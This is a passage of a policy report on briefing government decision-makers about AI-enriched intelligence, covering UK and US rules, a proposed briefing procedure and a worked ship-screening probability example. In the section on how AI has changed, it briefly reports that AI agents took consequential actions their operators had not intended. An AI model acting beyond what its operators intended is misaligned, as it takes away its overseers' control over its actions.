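One interviewee disagreed that decision-makers should need technical help, saying that if a report takes any skill to interpret, "it has gone wrong". On that view, analysts should deal with the technical doubts themselves and express whatever remains in the usual confidence rating. Hughes and colleagues thought that decision-makers might still need some basic technical skills, citing evidence to the official Covid-19 inquiry that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, struggled with statistics and charts during the pandemic. The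 example supports basic training for ministers but casts some doubt on short briefings, because Johnson had months of access to the country's leading scientific advisers.

### The briefing proposal

Hughes and colleagues recommended "short, optional expert briefings" immediately before high-stakes meetings where important decisions rest on AI-enriched intelligence. The experts would explain the key technical details and limitations, and decision-makers could consider the confidence ratings before the meeting began. The JIO and the National Security Secretariat would coordinate the briefings, drawing experts from scientific advisory councils and the network of Chief Scientific Advisers, the senior scientists who advise government departments.

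The recommendation also calls for guidance on when to offer briefings and for continuous review of whether decision-makers still need them. The researchers expected officials to want less assurance as they grew used to AI, which might eventually make briefings unnecessary. Making attendance optional and eventually ending the briefings are both open to dispute, partly because a minister can grow comfortable with a system that has not become more reliable.

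Many decisions would not qualify, because they draw on AI-enriched intelligence but do not depend on it. Before the meeting, somebody must work out what the decision depends on, and the study leaves the method for doing so to the later guidance.

The choice of experts involves a trade-off between independence and knowledge of the system. Chief Scientific Advisers are useful because they work outside the JIO, which would otherwise be explaining the limits of its own assessments. But an adviser may never have used the system, and the people who know it best may have built it. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay on training, warns that specialists may have an interest in making AI tools seem more valuable than they are, and that their training is often too narrow to teach them which questions a tool can answer. The essay concerns analysts,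 but a minister who relies on a specialist for a few minutes would be at least as exposed to these problems.

### How strong is the evidence?

The officials said they wanted a briefing, but the researchers did not test one by comparing groups with and without it. They studied what made officials feel confident, and confident officials can still be wrong. A better test would give several groups a mixture of correct and incorrect AI findings and brief only half of the groups. If briefings work, the briefed officials should reject more of the incorrect findings without also rejecting more of the correct ones.

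The sample was also small. Even if the 16 officials had been a random sample of senior decision-makers and had answered separately, their unanimous unease about opaque models would be compatible with about one in six such officials feeling no unease. If 17% felt none, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.83^16 ≈ 0.05). In fact, the officials discussed a single scenario together and the most knowledgeable led the discussion, so the exercise is closer to one conversation than to 16 independent answers.

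The officials also knew that researchers were watching them, and Hughes and colleagues warned that this might have changed their behaviour (the Hawthorne effect). It probably made them more careful, since few people want to look gullible in a study about trusting AI. In an exercise, officials can also ask for more corroboration and wait without consequence, whereas a real election would go ahead on schedule.

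The researchers also did not show a similar group the same findings attributed to a human source. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the officials' distrust of AI from their dislike of thin evidence.

AI has changed a great deal since then. Experts can measure a classifier's error rate on examples with known answers and give the result to a minister, but they would find it much harder to give one figure for a language model that answers open questions, or for an agent, a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Kanishka Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK's AI minister, cites government tests of the length of cyber tasks that leading models can reliably complete. That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, a rate of about twelvefold in eighteen months. Narayan also described recent incidents in which agents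 took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. Officials might now trust AI more because it can do more, or less because of such incidents, but nobody seems to have repeated the exercise to find out.

Some of the findings do not depend on a large sample, since one senior official who felt unable to decide is enough to show that the problem exists. A short briefing before a few major decisions would also take little time and effort, so it requires less evidence than a more demanding reform would. It still carries some risk, and one interviewee warned that detailed information about a tool could lead decision-makers to give the tool too much weight and disregard other sources.

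### What has the government done since?

The only official response on the public record seems to be the UK Government's news story *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, published on 23 April 2024, the same day as the study. In it, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, promised to "carefully consider" the findings, ten weeks before his party lost the general election. The announcement mentions training and guidance, but not accreditation or briefings before decisions.

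There is no public sign that the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO) and the National Security Secretariat have ever offered the briefings. The JIO's website mentions projects on crowd forecasting and emerging technologies, but no briefings on AI. Officials may have adopted the idea without announcing it, since much of their work is secret. Parliament can ask through the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists both bodies among the seven organisations that the committee oversees.

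There is also little on the public record about the other recommendations. Hughes and colleagues wanted PHIA, which sets the standards for analysts, to write guidance that included standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for telling decision-makers that AI had played a part. Eleven months later, PHIA published its current analytical standards and a guide to explaining uncertainty, neither of which mentions AI. Under the standards, analysts should state which sources matter most to their key judgements, but can choose whether to mention their methods. They can therefore leave out an AI model if they consider it a method, but should disclose it if they consider it a source and a key judgement depends on it. Analysts can reflect doubts about a model in the confidence ratings that PHIA describes, but there is no public advice on how much those doubts should lower a rating.

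The UK Government has moved faster on general AI guidance. In its 2024 announcement, it cited its Generative AI Framework as work already under way, and in February 2025 it followed this with a broader *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*. This advice is for public servants in general, so it does not replace guidance on intelligence assessments.

Three more recommendations concern the people who write and read assessments. Finished reports should stay readable for non-specialists, with technical detail available on request. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy, which trains analysts, should work out what AI training new and existing staff need. Decision-makers and their staff should receive basic briefings on how AI works and how agencies test it. The stated aim of these briefings was to build trust, which is an odd goal because some systems deserve less trust than people give them.

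The Academy does not appear to have published an analysis of training needs. In June 2026, *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* still described many analysts as lacking the understanding to judge what AI tools are doing. But the essay relies mainly on three publications from 2019 to 2024 rather than a survey of British analysts, so it is weak evidence about what the Academy has done.

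### Accrediting AI systems

The last recommendation was a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis. In 2024 the government had no agreed minimum technical standards for the AI it used. Under the programme, a system would have to meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and come with a record of its biases and the steps taken to reduce them. Each organisation would then check whether the system suited a particular problem, and the programme would accredit the organisation's way of checking. In the border case, an image model might have general accreditation, but the unit using it would still have to test whether it recognises tanks in snow.

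Accreditation could not replace a briefing, because even a system that meets every standard can be wrong about a particular ship. Accreditation can also go out of date, and Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine learning models got worse over time. They call for periodic review of AI systems, but their recommendation does not specify how long accreditation should last.

Powell and Oswald (2024), in *AI Assurance for UK National Security*, consider industry's involvement essential because government lacks the skills and money to keep up alone. But an agency that buys a model may not know how its developer trained or tested it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, a case study on the government's website, describes a framework that helps suppliers and agencies share this information. Its publication there does not oblige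 any agency to use the framework.

In January 2026 the centre returned to assurance, the testing and documentation that show whether an AI system is fit for a task. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 interviews with officials and companies. One interviewee said that national security bodies generally do assurance well, and they do most of it with their own staff. GCHQ has released Bailo, a tool that stores models with their model cards, which record each model's training data, intended use and limitations. Each card goes through a technical and a policy assessment. An expert could take much of the material for a briefing from such a card.

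The favourable view of national security bodies comes from a single interviewee, though, and good practice within those bodies does not establish a common standard. Karner and colleagues list the lack of certification and supplier standards among the obstacles to better assurance. They also found no independent body with the authority to inspect and approve AI systems for defence and security. They recommend certifying the companies that test AI, but this would not accredit the intelligence systems themselves. Nearly two years after the original study, the accreditation programme still did not seem to exist, at least in public.

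The Ministry of Defence has gone further in writing rules. Its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that in 2024 the ministry published detailed directives on dependable AI that apply across defence. They should therefore cover Defence Intelligence, the ministry's own intelligence body, but not the JIO or GCHQ. But people interviewed by Karner and colleagues in autumn 2025 described the ministry's ability to assure AI as "not mature" and "in an exploratory phase".

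## What do existing rules require?

No published US or UK rule appears to require that decision-makers receive an expert briefing. Existing rules mostly govern the work done before a decision. Agencies must test and register their AI systems, analysts must cite AI tools and take responsibility for what they write, and readers should usually be told that AI was used. Most of these rules are American, and President Trump rescinded some of the most relevant ones in June 2026.

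### Who answers for an AI system's findings

The main American rule is Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before President Biden left office. The Trump administration later made technical amendments to reflect its repeal of diversity policies.

Under Section D.6, intelligence staff remain responsible and accountable for the analysis and decisions they draw from AI. They must understand what each system is suitable for and be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate.

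That clause requires that analysts be able to reject a finding, but not that they check it. An analyst could accept a hundred vehicle counts without opening one photograph and still comply, as long as the software allowed corrections. Accountability should make analysts more careful, but only if they expect their mistakes to be discovered.

Only intelligence staff have this right to challenge. Agencies must give recipients of a report, such as cabinet secretaries, a notice (for example, a watermark) when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. The rule has exceptions for operational reasons, for security, and for protecting sources and methods, meaning how an agency obtains its information. The last exception could be wide, because an AI tool is itself a method. An agency has little reason to hide its software from the president, but it might well drop the notice from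 a version that goes to hundreds of officers or to an ally.

The directive does not define "substantially influenced". In the border case, the image model's vehicle counts would surely qualify, while a machine translation that a linguist had corrected might not. Triage tools are harder to classify, because one may have shaped the report by ranking an important intercept so low that nobody read it, even though no sentence in the report comes from the tool. Even a correct notice or watermark would show the cabinet secretary only that AI was used, not whether the image model performs badly in snow.

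### Audits, the model registry and waivers

Directive 505 also creates records that an expert could use to prepare a briefing. Agencies must periodically audit their AI systems, and their staff must be able to review and verify the results. Agencies must also keep testing for unexpected shifts in performance and have a process for deciding whether a system suits a given use. Hughes and colleagues wanted British organisations to make a similar check under their accreditation programme.

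Agencies must enter every model in a central registry that staff across the intelligence community can search, with some exceptions for secrecy. An analyst who receives a finding from another agency's model could look the model up there, but the entry will help the analyst judge the finding only if it includes test results. The community's chief AI officer decides what the entries contain. Agencies must also give at least 30 days' notice of any planned change to an AI system that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. Notice matters most when one model uses another's output.

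These duties all concern a system's general performance. The directive does not require anyone to recheck a particular finding when a major decision depends on it.

Agencies can also waive the minimum practices for managing AI risk. They must report each waiver within three days to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, who makes it available to ODNI's civil liberties office. They do not have to tell readers of the resulting intelligence. A report could therefore rely on a system that had not undergone a normally required test, and its readers would see the same watermark as on any other report.

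Directive 505 largely exempts tools that are free and available to the public, provided the agency uses them on the same terms as everyone else, without modifying them and in line with other laws and policies. The directive's risk management rules still apply, but section D.6 does not. The directive therefore doesn't require an analyst who summarises foreign news with a free chatbot to say so, but it does require this of a colleague who uses the agency's own copy of the same model. The exemption presumably saves agencies from registering every search engine with an AI feature, but readers have as much reason to want a warning about the first summary as about the second.

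### How analysts cite AI

A separate sourcing standard, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, partly closes this gap. ODNI issued the current version in December 2024. It covers public information, commercial data and the open-source intelligence that analysts produce from them. The 2017 version did not mention AI, according to a guide by Pangea Research, but under the new one analysts treat an AI tool as a source. Readers of a human-source report expect to learn what access the person had and how reliable they have been. For an AI tool, the equivalent details include its training data, accuracy, model version, settings and prompt.

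The settings can change a finding considerably. With an image model, for example, the analyst chooses the score above which an object counts as a tank. The model might report 120 tanks in a photograph at a threshold of 0.5, but only 70 at 0.9. At the lower threshold, it misses fewer real tanks but counts more tractors as tanks. A reader who sees "120 tanks" without the threshold cannot tell which error to worry about.

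When an analyst cites a chatbot's output, the prompt may be the most useful detail to include, because a reviewer who can read it can spot a leading question. Babel Street, which sells open-source intelligence software, gives a sample citation that names the platform and quotes the whole prompt, a request for a report on the city of Beijing.

In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Chris Rasmussen, a senior adviser at ODNI, says analysts can now cite an AI system's judgements and scores, along with how the system reached them. He also thinks people still have to do part of the work, but this is his advice, since a citation standard cannot make anyone check the answer they cite.

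Perez reports that the standard applies to all-source reports as well as purely open-source ones, but its citation rules seem to cover only the public and commercial material in them. In the border case, a photograph from a commercial satellite counts as commercially available information, so the analyst should cite the image model that counted the tanks. If a spy satellite took the photograph, the rules do not seem to apply, even if the same model counted the tanks. Directive 203 would still require the analyst to describe the quality of the sources and methods, but it does not require a version, a prompt or a threshold. In the Chinese ship case, where a chatbot mixes public information with secret intercepts, the citation rules seem to cover only the public information.

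The required detail also depends on the product. A full assessment must describe the quality of each source, while a daily media summary only needs to identify its sources, and internal research files need no formal citations. If a fast-changing source helped shape their conclusions, analysts must keep a record of it for at least a year. Such records could be valuable for AI output because a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently the next day. But busy decision-makers rarely read citations, so these details are more likely to help an expert preparing a briefing.

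### What US law requires on testing

The main statute here is section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code. Only Congress can change it, whereas a new Director of National Intelligence can rewrite a directive. Congress enacted the section in the intelligence authorisation act for 2023 and has since amended it. The U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* showed it as current law in April 2026.

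In the text that congress.wiki reproduces, the Director must set minimum guidelines for evaluating AI models and review them every year. The guidelines cover when agencies should retrain or retire a model, what documents auditors should receive, and when to test a model's resistance to tampering. For systems that agencies buy, the guidelines must specify how contracts will enforce performance targets. As far as possible, the policies must also apply to public models that agencies run on classified networks, so they should cover a commercial chatbot running on such a network.

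The intelligence community's chief AI officer must also set standards for testing models "in proportion to risk", with benchmarks for common uses. The law lists machine translation, object detection and object recognition as examples. These are easier to test than drafting, but the list is not exhaustive, so the chief AI officer could set a standard for drafting too.

Testing in proportion to risk is sensible, but the risk of a general-purpose model depends on how people use it. Someone might use a chatbot to summarise a speech, then use it later that day to produce intelligence that a decision depends on. Testers cannot anticipate the second use before purchase, so somebody has to notice when the stakes have risen.

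### The 2024 framework

The rule that came closest to protecting readers of AI-generated reports is probably no longer in force. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) accompanied it. The framework barred the military and the intelligence agencies from distributing reports or intelligence analysis "based solely on AI outputs" without warning readers of this.

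The word "solely" was a weak point because an agency could argue that an AI-generated report no longer rested solely on AI once an analyst had added a paragraph of background. Directive 505, which Haines approved three months later, is harder to avoid because it also covers material that AI "substantially influenced".

The framework also set extra conditions for "high-impact" uses, including those where AI output was "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create significant risks to national security or international norms. This is close to the idea of load-bearing intelligence. The framework presumed a use was high-impact if AI was the sole means of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis.

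Before a high-impact use, an agency had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks and test the system in realistic conditions. Where feasible, someone outside the development team had to evaluate the system for its intended purpose. The agency had to train operators in the system's limits and likely failures, and guard against automation bias. It also needed a procedure for senior leaders to approve uses that posed significant risks.

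That approval procedure was the closest thing to a briefing, since a leader who must approve a system has a chance to ask how it fails. But the leader approved a type of use, perhaps months in advance, and someone else might make the decisions based on the output. The framework required training for the people who operated the AI but not for those who acted on its findings.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive these practices for up to a year at a time, for instance if following them would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer could not delegate this power and had to report each waiver to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers every year.

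### Which rules are still in force?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls Biden's memorandum outdated and a burden on AI adoption. Biden's officials wrote the 2024 framework to carry out that memorandum, so the framework is almost certainly rescinded too, including its ban on unlabelled AI-only reports.

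The status of Directive 505, which Trump's memorandum does not name, is less clear. It could count as "associated guidance" because its stated aims include advancing the goals of Biden's memorandum. But it also rests on the National Security Act and the law on AI testing, neither of which a president can rescind. Trump's memorandum also orders agencies to update their existing policies once new guidance arrives, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed.

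Directive 505 was probably still in force in December 2026, based on the legal argument and two public lists, though such lists can be out of date. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* included it in April 2026, with a notice that the community's policies were under review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, which marks withdrawn directives, still listed it without that mark in July.

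Parts of the directive may have little effect, however, because it requires impact assessments "consistent with" Biden's memorandum and framework and takes its minimum practices for managing risk from the same two documents. Agencies may still follow the versions that ODNI wrote into its own guidance, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they do. Section D.6's rules on accountability, disclosure and the right to reject a finding are in a stronger position because they don't depend on either document.

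Trump's memorandum ordered several replacements. A policy on governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September 2026, and standard methods for testing AI by 3 October. The intelligence agencies and the Pentagon also had until 3 October to start a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do. Neither the governance policy nor the testing methods appears to be public. The policy should resemble the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules still require testing and human oversight for AI classed as high-impact, so some of the 2024 framework may return. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could contain rules on briefing that outsiders cannot see.

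Directive 505 may also change again. In March 2026, ODNI was developing a policy framework and standards to speed the adoption of AI in cybersecurity and other tools, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026).

Outside experts disagree about how much Trump's memorandum changed. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it voices support for constitutional rights without protecting them. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) considers it part of a more cautious approach than the administration took in early 2025. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former official who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change,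 since both presidents wanted people in the chain of command to remain accountable for AI.

EPIC's title is more accurate on the narrower question of what a decision-maker learns. The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable and calls for rigorous testing, but it does not require AI-generated reports to be labeled. Its accountability paragraph makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, but does not mention the accuracy of intelligence. The memorandum does require agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help the experts who give briefings, because they should at least know which version produced a finding.

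The loss of the framework probably matters most for the military. Directive 505 binds the organisations of the intelligence community, which include the Defense Intelligence Agency but not the combatant commands. The directive probably does not apply to reports by an analyst at Special Operations Command unless the analyst works for one of those organisations. Until June 2026, the framework required combatant commands to put a warning on reports based solely on AI, but no public rule now seems to require one.

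### The Pentagon and Congress

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an AI Acceleration Strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". According to Schuler, the strategy promotes AI for decisions from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Its other goals are to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster and to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. That deadline leaves little time to learn how each model fails.

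The Pentagon has kept its principles for responsible AI, which require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable, and personnel to exercise appropriate judgement. A system is traceable if the relevant people understand the technology and can examine its data and methods, and governable if people can detect unintended behaviour and switch it off. A commander could cite the traceability principle to ask for a briefing, but the principles do not oblige anyone to offer one.

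Military and intelligence organisations apply the principles differently. Lillis and Cohen found that they use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI generates. Suppose a commander receives two reports about the same ship, both marked as checked. An analyst may have reread every intercept for one report, while for the other somebody may have asked a second chatbot whether the first was right. The commander would need to ask what "checked" meant each time. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, question whether the Pentagon can evaluate AI systems before it deploys them.

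In the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and to write a common framework for doing so by June 2027. The intelligence authorisation act that passed with it also focuses on testing, security and procurement. Neither act appears to require anyone to review individual AI-enriched reports before a decision.

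In June 2026, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, urged Congress to use the 2027 acts to write the new memorandum's assurance and accountability rules into law. A future president could not then remove them without Congress. But the memorandum does not require a briefing, so writing its rules into law would not create that requirement.

### British defence policy and NATO

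The British principle closest to a briefing requirement is one of five for AI in defence that the Ministry of Defence set out in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). It requires relevant individuals to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and developers to design systems with ways for people to gain that understanding. A minister about to approve a strike based on an AI finding is surely a relevant individual. But the policy leaves open what counts as appropriate understanding, so a defence organisation could decide that a sentence in the written report is enough.

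The ministry's 2024 directives on dependable AI put the principles into practice, partly by having defence organisations appoint senior officers responsible for AI, but the directives do not bind the JIO.

NATO's members adopted six principles for AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, accountability, explainability, reliability, governability and the reduction of bias. They are commitments between governments, and each ally decides how to carry them out. Directive 505 may be more useful to a British minister who reads American intelligence, because its duty to inform recipients is not limited to Americans. But an agency could easily use the exception for sources and methods to remove the notice before sharing a report with Britain.

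| Rule | Who must act | What the decision-maker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 505 (probably still in force) | US intelligence agencies and their staff | That AI produced or substantially influenced the material, unless an exception applies |
| Standard 206-01 | US analysts who cite public or commercial information | Details such as the model and prompt, if the decision-maker reads the citations |
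| Section 3334m | The Director of National Intelligence and chief AI officers | Nothing directly |
| 2024 framework (almost certainly rescinded in June 2026) | US intelligence agencies and the military | That a report rested solely on AI |
| Trump's 2026 memorandum | US agency heads and commanders | Nothing directly, though secret or later rules may add something |
| Pentagon's responsible AI principles | US military personnel | Nothing specific |
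| UK defence principles | British defence organisations | Enough for an "appropriate" understanding, which the policy does not define |
| NATO principles | Allied governments | Whatever each government decides |

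## How would a briefing before a decision work, step by step?

No government appears to have published a procedure for expert briefings. Hughes and colleagues proposed who should give them and when, but left much of the rest to later guidance. A workable procedure could have seven steps and take a few hours or days, so an emergency would need a shorter version. Only parts of this procedure are based on published sources, and the other parts are inferred from how AI-enriched intelligence goes wrong.

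| Step | Who does it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the AI finding is load-bearing | Analysts and the decision-maker's office | Hughes and colleagues reserve briefings for load-bearing decisions; the test is inferred |
| Trace the finding to its raw sources | An analyst who did not write the report | British standards call for an auditable record; a fresh check before the decision is inferred |
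| Seek corroboration | Analysts | Officials in the 2024 exercise asked for it |
| Choose a briefer | In the UK, the JIO and the National Security Secretariat | Hughes and colleagues name the pool of experts; excluding the tool's builders and the report's authors is inferred |
| Brief the decision-maker | The briefer | Hughes and colleagues list technical details, limitations and confidence ratings; the ten-minute format is inferred |
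| Record doubts and dissent | The official who takes the minutes | Inferred |
| Decide, delay or ask for more | The decision-maker | Inferred, with some support from interviews with senior officers |

### Is the finding load-bearing?

A simple way to test whether a decision depends on an AI finding is to leave the finding out and ask whether the decision-maker would still make the same choice. In the border case, the minister is considering sanctions because the analysts judge an attack highly likely. Without the image model's vehicle counts, they might call it only a realistic possibility, and the minister might wait. The decision would then depend on the counts. It would not if intercepts and diplomatic reporting were enough to keep the judgement at "highly likely". The analysts know how far the judgement would move, but only the minister's office knows how much movement would change the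 decision, so they have to apply the test together.

Removing everything that one system produced is safer than removing its findings one at a time. Suppose the report cites vehicle counts at two railheads, both from the same model. If the analysts remove either count, the other still supports the judgement, so neither looks essential, but a fault in the model could make both wrong. The analysts also have to remove any forecast that used the counts.

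The test works badly for triage tools, because the report contains no sentence to cross out. An analyst could instead read a random sample of the intercepts that the tool ranked too low for anyone to see. If 300 of them contain nothing relevant, the share of relevant ones among the rest is probably below 1%. That may not be reassuring if the tool ranked 50,000 intercepts too low, since 1% of them is 500.

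Decisions to do nothing are also easy to overlook. A minister may take no action because a model found no tanks near the border, and that decision relies on the model as much as a decision to respond to a count of 400 would. But if no meeting is held, nobody is likely to arrange a briefing.

### Tracing and corroborating it

Next, an analyst works backwards from the sentence in the finished report to the model's output, and from there to the material the model used. For a translated intercept, a linguist listens to the passage again. If the model found 400 vehicles, the analyst can open a random sample of the images, along with those where the model's score was lowest. If several models worked in a row, the analyst should check what each one passed to the next. For a complex forecast, the analyst has to look up how the model's earlier forecasts turned out in similar situations. If the analyst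 can't get the raw material, for instance because an ally won't share it, the decision-maker should know this.

Corroboration takes longer, so it makes sense to seek it only for findings that the decision depends on. Hughes and colleagues suggest comparing the outputs of several models. This could catch random errors, but the models may have learned from the same data or read the same false report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than confirmation from a source that no model produced or processed.

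For each piece of supporting evidence, the analyst can check whether it would exist without the AI's finding. A second satellite's photograph of the railhead would exist either way, and would show an empty yard if the AI had reported vehicles that weren't there. A warning from a friendly government might not exist without the finding, because its officials may have written it after reading what the AI reported.

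### Choosing the briefer

The briefer should not have built the tool or written the report, because people have a reason to defend their own work. Before the briefing, the briefer should question the builder and the author and read the model's test results. The builder can wait outside the room in case the briefer can't answer a question. The analyst should be in the room, because the minister will also have questions about the rest of the evidence.

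The briefing is short but takes a lot of preparation. A scientific adviser who has never seen the system might need a day to prepare, as well as the right security clearance. Governments could shorten the preparation by keeping a list of cleared experts who each know a few of the systems in regular use.

### What should ten minutes cover?

Hughes and colleagues asked only that briefings be short. Ten minutes is a guess at what a minister would sit through, and it is enough time for five questions:

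- What did the system do, and which parts of the report came from it?
- How often was it wrong when people tested it on this kind of case?
- What has nobody tested it on?
- What evidence is there that does not depend on the system?
- What would change the judgement?

The briefer should answer these questions without waiting for the minister to ask, because few of the officials in the 2024 exercise raised such points. The briefer should give separate error rates for false alarms and missed cases, and say how many test cases there were. Gaps in testing may matter more than the error rates, for example if nobody has tested the image model on images taken in snow.

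Analysts should already have an answer to the last question. A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, which ODNI released in 2024, quotes the 2007 version of Directive 203. Under that version, American analysts were to identify, where appropriate, indicators that would raise or lower their confidence or make them revise a judgement. British confidence statements serve a similar purpose.

The briefer should also explain any confidence figure the model gives, because people interpret such figures differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked eight American chatbot users in interviews what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One thought high confidence meant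 the system had already checked its answer, so she didn't need to. The participants were aged 16 to 29 and none was a minister, but a minister with no technical training could easily make the same mistake.

### After the briefing

The official taking the minutes should record which version of the system produced the finding, what the decision-maker asked, what the briefer could not answer, and who disagreed and why. Hughes and colleagues take as one lesson from the Butler review the need for a culture that values challenge, and a written dissent is harder to ignore than a spoken one. The records would also show over time whether briefings catch errors. But people may speak less freely if they expect a public inquiry to read their words.

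The decision-maker then has to act, wait or ask for more information. Waiting makes sense only if new information could change the decision. Isaksen and McNaught (2019), in *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, interviewed ten senior Norwegian officers who use military intelligence and eight analysts who produce it. All of them thought it important to know whether more collection and analysis could reduce the uncertainty enough to change the decision. The officers did not want to miss an opportunity while waiting for information that would make little difference. A delay should therefore have an end date and a specific purpose, such as waiting for a satellite pass on Thursday that will show whether the vehicles have moved. The decision-maker can also take a smaller step that is easy to reverse, such as preparing sanctions without announcing them.

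### An invented example: the flagged ship

Suppose one ship in 10,000 on a trade route carries illicit weapons parts. A screening tool flags 95% of the ships that carry them and 1% of the ships that don't. The tool has flagged a ship, and a minister must decide whether the navy should board it.

Guilty ships are so rare that nearly all flags are false alarms, as in the search for nuclear cargoes described earlier. This ship has about a 0.9% chance of being guilty.

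Now suppose a port official who has never heard of the flag reports that the crew loaded unmarked crates at night. Analysts think such a report is 20 times as likely if the ship is guilty as if it is innocent. The easiest way to combine the evidence is to multiply odds. The odds of guilt are 1 to 9,999 before the flag. The flag multiplies them by 95, because the tool is 95 times as likely to flag a guilty ship as an innocent one, and the port report multiplies them by 20.

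| What the analysts have | Odds of guilt | Probability | Yardstick phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information on this ship | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% | Remote chance |
| The flag | 1 to 105 | 0.9% | Remote chance |
| The flag and an independent report | 1 to 5.3 | 16% | Highly unlikely |
| The flag and a report that repeats it | 1 to 105 | 0.9% | Remote chance |
| The flag and two independent reports | 3.8 to 1 | 79% | Close to "highly likely" |

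Even with good independent evidence, it is still highly unlikely that the ship is guilty. A report that only repeats the flag adds nothing.

Even a small chance that the report was not independent also greatly lowers the probability of guilt. Suppose an independent report would appear for 80% of guilty ships and 4% of innocent ones, which gives the ratio of 20. Suppose also a one in ten chance that the official was just repeating the flag, in which case the report would have appeared whether or not the ship was guilty. The ratio then falls from 20 to about 6, and the probability of guilt from 16% to about 5%. Finding out what the port official was told, and by whom, could therefore matter more than another technical test of the tool.

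The minister should also ask where the 1% false alarm rate came from. If the testers tried the tool on 300 innocent ships and it flagged three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. With the port report included, the probability of guilt could be anywhere from 6% to nearly 50%. If the briefer gives only the 1% figure, the calculation will look much more certain than it is.

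Boarding the ship may still be justified when a real cargo is "highly unlikely". At 16%, boarding is worthwhile if missing a real cargo would do more than about five times as much harm as boarding an innocent ship. With the flag alone, missing a real cargo would have to do more than about 105 times as much harm. A request to inspect the ship at its next port does less harm if the ship is innocent, so it needs less evidence. The briefer can supply the probability, but the minister must weigh these harms.

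The example is simpler than most real cases because it assumes known error rates. No error rates are public for the chatbot behind the false report that Lillis and Cohen described, so a briefer in that case could not have done this calculation and would have had to go back to the reporting on the cargo manifest.

### From many measurements to one rating

Ministers rarely see figures like these. Hughes and colleagues describe how an analyst would first condense them, a process they call dimensionality reduction. The analyst starts with several technical details, such as error rates, precision and recall at different thresholds, and the origin of the training data. These are reduced to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency in the past, which are then combined into a single "statistical confidence" rating. The analyst uses that rating, along with everything else they know about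 the case, to choose the Probability Yardstick phrase and write the confidence statement.

Summarising the test results in a phrase helps busy ministers, many of whom would not follow a paragraph on recall at different thresholds. It also keeps the technical judgement with the analyst, who can see the evidence. But Hughes and colleagues give no formula for combining accuracy with consistency, or for turning the result into a phrase, so two analysts could reach different ratings from the same test results.

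Accuracy can also mislead when what an analyst is looking for is rare. The ship-screening tool gives the right answer for 99% of ships. A tool that never flagged anything would be right for 99.99% of them but miss every illicit cargo. A rating based on overall accuracy would favour this useless tool, and checking for consistency wouldn't help, because the tool gives the same answer every time.

A single rating also leaves out the number of test cases, the conditions in which a model fails (such as snow), and the balance between false alarms and misses. A minister mostly needs to know about false alarms when deciding whether to board a ship, and about misses when deciding whether to let it pass.

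Analysts may also count the same doubt twice, because the rating affects both the probability phrase and the confidence statement. The paper that ODNI released notes that the factors behind the two overlap, which confuses both analysts and readers. Analysts should not be almost certain of a judgment when the evidence for it is weak, and the paper calls it nonsensical to say with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow.

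One solution is to put the best estimate in the probability phrase and use the confidence statement to explain how much it could change. For the ship, the phrase would be "highly unlikely", and the statement would add that the estimate could rise to nearly 50% if further tests showed fewer false alarms. This fits PHIA's guidance, under which confidence can show how easily a judgement could change.

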